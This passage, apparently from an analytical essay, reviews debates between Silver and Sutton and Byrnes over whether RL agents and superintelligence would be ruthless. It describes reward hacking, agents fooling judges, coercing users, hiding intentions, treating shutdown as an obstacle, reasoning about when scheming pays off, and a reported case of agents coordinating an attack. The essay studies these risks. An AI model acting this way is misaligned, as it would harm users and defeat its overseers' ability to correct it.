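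Investors have put a lot of money into this approach. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through RL. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). In September the company confirmed six senior hires, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Sutton is pursuing learning from experience at his own Oak Lab.

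None of this shows that the approach will work. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable still had no product in June. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still believe that language models can achieve a great deal.

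### What experience would teach about people

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would bring new dangers. People would have fewer chances to step in when an agent works alone for months, and a system that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see benefits for safety. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries or upsets people and change it. Developers could also correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. And physical trials, such as drug tests, take time, which may slow AI systems that improve themselves.

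Silver and Sutton sketch a system that learns on two levels. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. As the agent learns to raise that reward, the network uses the user's reports of satisfaction to adjust the mix of measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning, though Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

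In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with them that powerful AI will come from agents like these, but he expects their plan to produce agents that don't care whether their users live or die. An agent that gets its reward from a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker. An agent given five years to raise a user's Spanish exam score could steal money and bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

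Adjusting the mixture doesn't reassure Byrnes either. If every possible combination of a hundred measurements would reward something dangerous, choosing among them flexibly still produces a dangerous agent. In *Foom & Doom 2* he traces the difficulty partly to programmers writing reward functions in code rather than natural language. Developers of language models already partly get around this by having another language model judge the answers, since it can apply a word like "fair", but an agent may then learn to fool the judge.

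Byrnes grants that developers can fix such faults for now by switching an agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, because it would then have a reason to hide its intentions. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could redirect a system told to make paperclips before it consumed the Earth's resources, but this assumes that the system would let them.

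The paint shaker and the bribed examiner are thought experiments about a very capable agent that pursues only its reward. Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch. Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton seems less worried. In a talk, he said these AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether people fear them because of what they are like or out of distrust of outsiders. Byrnes replies that Sutton's own paper uses future agents' algorithms to predict what they will be able to do, and that people can reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

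The disagreement also concerns ordinary conduct. Silver and Sutton's agents would learn about norms largely from how people react when someone breaks them. Byrnes thinks that if an agent has an incentive to follow norms in 95 per cent of situations, we should not expect it to follow them in the other 5 per cent. As the example of unpunished breaches showed, he is right if the agent can tell the two kinds of situation apart, and long experience of people would probably make it better at doing so.

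### Byrnes's argument about superintelligence

In February 2026, Byrnes argued that starting from imitation wouldn't protect people from this outcome either. The argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* has four steps:

1. A system that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't.
2. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. To get there, a system has to search for whatever achieves some goal.
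3. Such a search is ruthless by default, because it uses any means that help.
4. If language models go on relying on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and people will eventually build another kind of AI that does. If someone does make language models superintelligent, it will be by adding powerful search. Either way, the protection that came from imitation is lost.

Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI is the more likely path. He acknowledges that a larger group of people who worry about AI, including many at Anthropic, don't expect superintelligence to be ruthless by default, meaning without techniques that nobody has invented yet.

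The claim that imitators are not ruthless fits much of the evidence. Yudkowsky has raised doubts about it, which Byrnes has answered, and commenters on the essay mostly criticized the other steps in its argument. But an imitator can still lie, free-ride and hold grudges as people do, so "not ruthless" is a low standard.

### Whether imitation can go beyond human knowledge

Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. He doubts that they would develop new sciences and technologies comparable to those humanity has built since 30,000 BC.

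The models would need somewhere to keep what they discovered. Byrnes argues that they couldn't rely on their context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, because models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas absent from their training. They would have to keep training on their own discoveries, so something would have to select which ones to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. Byrnes concludes that the selection would have to depend on whether the ideas served some goal, which brings in the search he considers dangerous.

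One reader objected that this only describes poor imitation, since people invented writing and a perfect imitator of people would invent it too. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating a person at a given moment. A model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to develop a subject that nobody has written about.

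The same reader wondered whether capable adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking careful notes. Byrnes thinks they couldn't. To invent linear algebra, for example, each newcomer would first have to learn many unfamiliar, interconnected concepts. That takes much longer than an hour, so nobody would get far enough to add anything, however good the notes were.

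Another reader proposed that a model could think for a long time, write up its conclusions and train on the best of them. Byrnes expects this to fail as well, because the model would become more confident in any mistake it trained on and build on that mistake in the next round.

These are predictions about a fast-changing technology, and Byrnes admits that people are probably already trying the last proposal and will find out how far it gets. A single impressive discovery by a language model wouldn't refute him, since his test calls for new fields built on other new fields. But the sealed box is a stricter condition than companies face. They can let models run experiments, consult people and test software in the real world, all of which would catch some errors. Byrnes thinks these checks would bring in the dangerous kind of search, because they select for whatever works. If he is right, a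 lot depends on how much of this selection a model can go through before it loses the human character it started with.

### Whether a human character would last

Several readers hoped that a model built on imitation could become a capable planner and keep human-like goals. One thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep such a system "nice" by training its character early and continuing to reinforce it. The result might resemble an excellent scientist or entrepreneur who is ambitious but has firm principles. This reader was more nervous about superintelligence but thought the approach might work for it too.

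Byrnes replied that endless learning would dilute whatever the model had taken from pretraining. If each year of further learning added a tenth as much data as pretraining, pretraining's share of all the data would fall to half after ten years and a tenth after ninety. The reader answered that developers could keep mixing in character training. If they reserved 5 per cent of each year's data for it, that share would stay the same however long the learning continued.

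Byrnes doubts that the effect of the extra training would last. In a later reply, he explains that character training works because the model has learned from human writing that honest text is more likely to follow a statement such as "I will be honest." If everyone who promised in writing to be honest had then lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model moves from its pretraining, the less reason there is to expect this connection to hold.

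Developers could instead have a fixed copy of an earlier model judge the answers. Byrnes expects that strong training pressure to score well with a fixed judge will lead a model to answers that the judge wrongly rates highly. If developers keep the pressure weak, with something like a KL penalty, he thinks the corrections will eventually be too small to bring back a model that has drifted far.

Earlier experiments partly support both sides. The silent teacher exploited errors in a frozen model, much as Byrnes fears. But OpenAI's trait-trained model kept most of its good conduct after harmful fine-tuning. Neither experiment involved anything like centuries of open-ended learning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) says that selecting a persona works well today but is a risky plan for superintelligence, because the persona account is incomplete.

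Byrnes also says he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only with rewards for checkable answers and got one that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if RL made a model's written reasoning unreadable in any language and the model still wasn't psychopathic. The Cosmos Institute, which is far more optimistic, said a similar result would count against its own view. Both therefore attribute current models' decent conduct largely to human text, but they disagree about how long its influence can last.

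### Whether search has to be ruthless

Byrnes agrees that people also search for ways to get what they want and that most of them aren't ruthless. He thinks this is because evolution gave people an innate reward system that makes them care about others and about fitting in. He thinks programmers could probably write a reward function with a similar effect, but says nobody knows how. So his claim that search is ruthless by default is partly about what researchers don't yet know how to do.

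One reader thought developers might not need to understand human social instincts to reproduce their effect. People who only pretended to care about their friends often gave themselves away, so evolution favoured people who really did care. Developers can observe an AI system much more closely than people can observe each other, and could select for sincerity in the same way.

Byrnes answers that a clever schemer can copy any honest behaviour that succeeds. Selection would then at best be neutral between honest agents and schemers, and he thinks it would more likely favour schemers. He also doubts that keeping up a pretence takes much mental effort. He thinks lying tires most people because of how it makes them feel, so it wouldn't tire an agent without such feelings.

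Whether an agent benefits from scheming depends on how reliably it can predict detection. If it gains 1 point by cheating unnoticed and loses 19 if caught, cheating is worthwhile only when it is more than 95 per cent sure of getting away with it. A superintelligent agent might often be that sure, especially if it could recognise tests. Tools for reading a system's internal activity could make it less certain. Byrnes considers this an important caveat, but doesn't find it very reassuring. He expects that developers who found a scheming system and trained another in the same way would get another schemer. If they trained the system to make the warning signs disappear, it might learn to hide its thoughts.

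### Pressure from other agents

Agents that buy, sell and negotiate for companies will deal with one another, even if no developer trained them to compete. A company whose agent gives in too easily loses money. It can switch to another model, write a more aggressive prompt or train the agent on its results, as El and Zou did with winning messages. Competition could therefore shape a system after release, even if the developer trained it only with imitation and rewards for checkable work.

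METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents under test had coordinated to attack an outside company. The agents had been trained first by imitation and then by RL. The attack shows that systems trained this way can coordinate against human norms, but it isn't evidence about the effect of competitive training.

Other agents might also restrain ruthless ones. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that people and AIs could learn to recognise ruthless systems and refuse to deal with them. Such systems would still do damage, but they might never gain enough power to defeat a coalition of agents that can cooperate. Byrnes replied that he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, in which case the coalition would have no superintelligent members. He added that a smart ruthless system would act cooperatively whenever that benefited it. He accepted that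 the outcome might change if AIs could read each other's minds. The reader thought AIs could at least infer a good deal about how other AIs make decisions by observing them.

Another reader expected customers to provide some protection, because they wouldn't buy systems that behaved worse than today's. That protection should work when an agent cheats its owner. If it cheats other people on its owner's behalf, the owner has less reason to complain, and those people may have had no say in which agent they dealt with.
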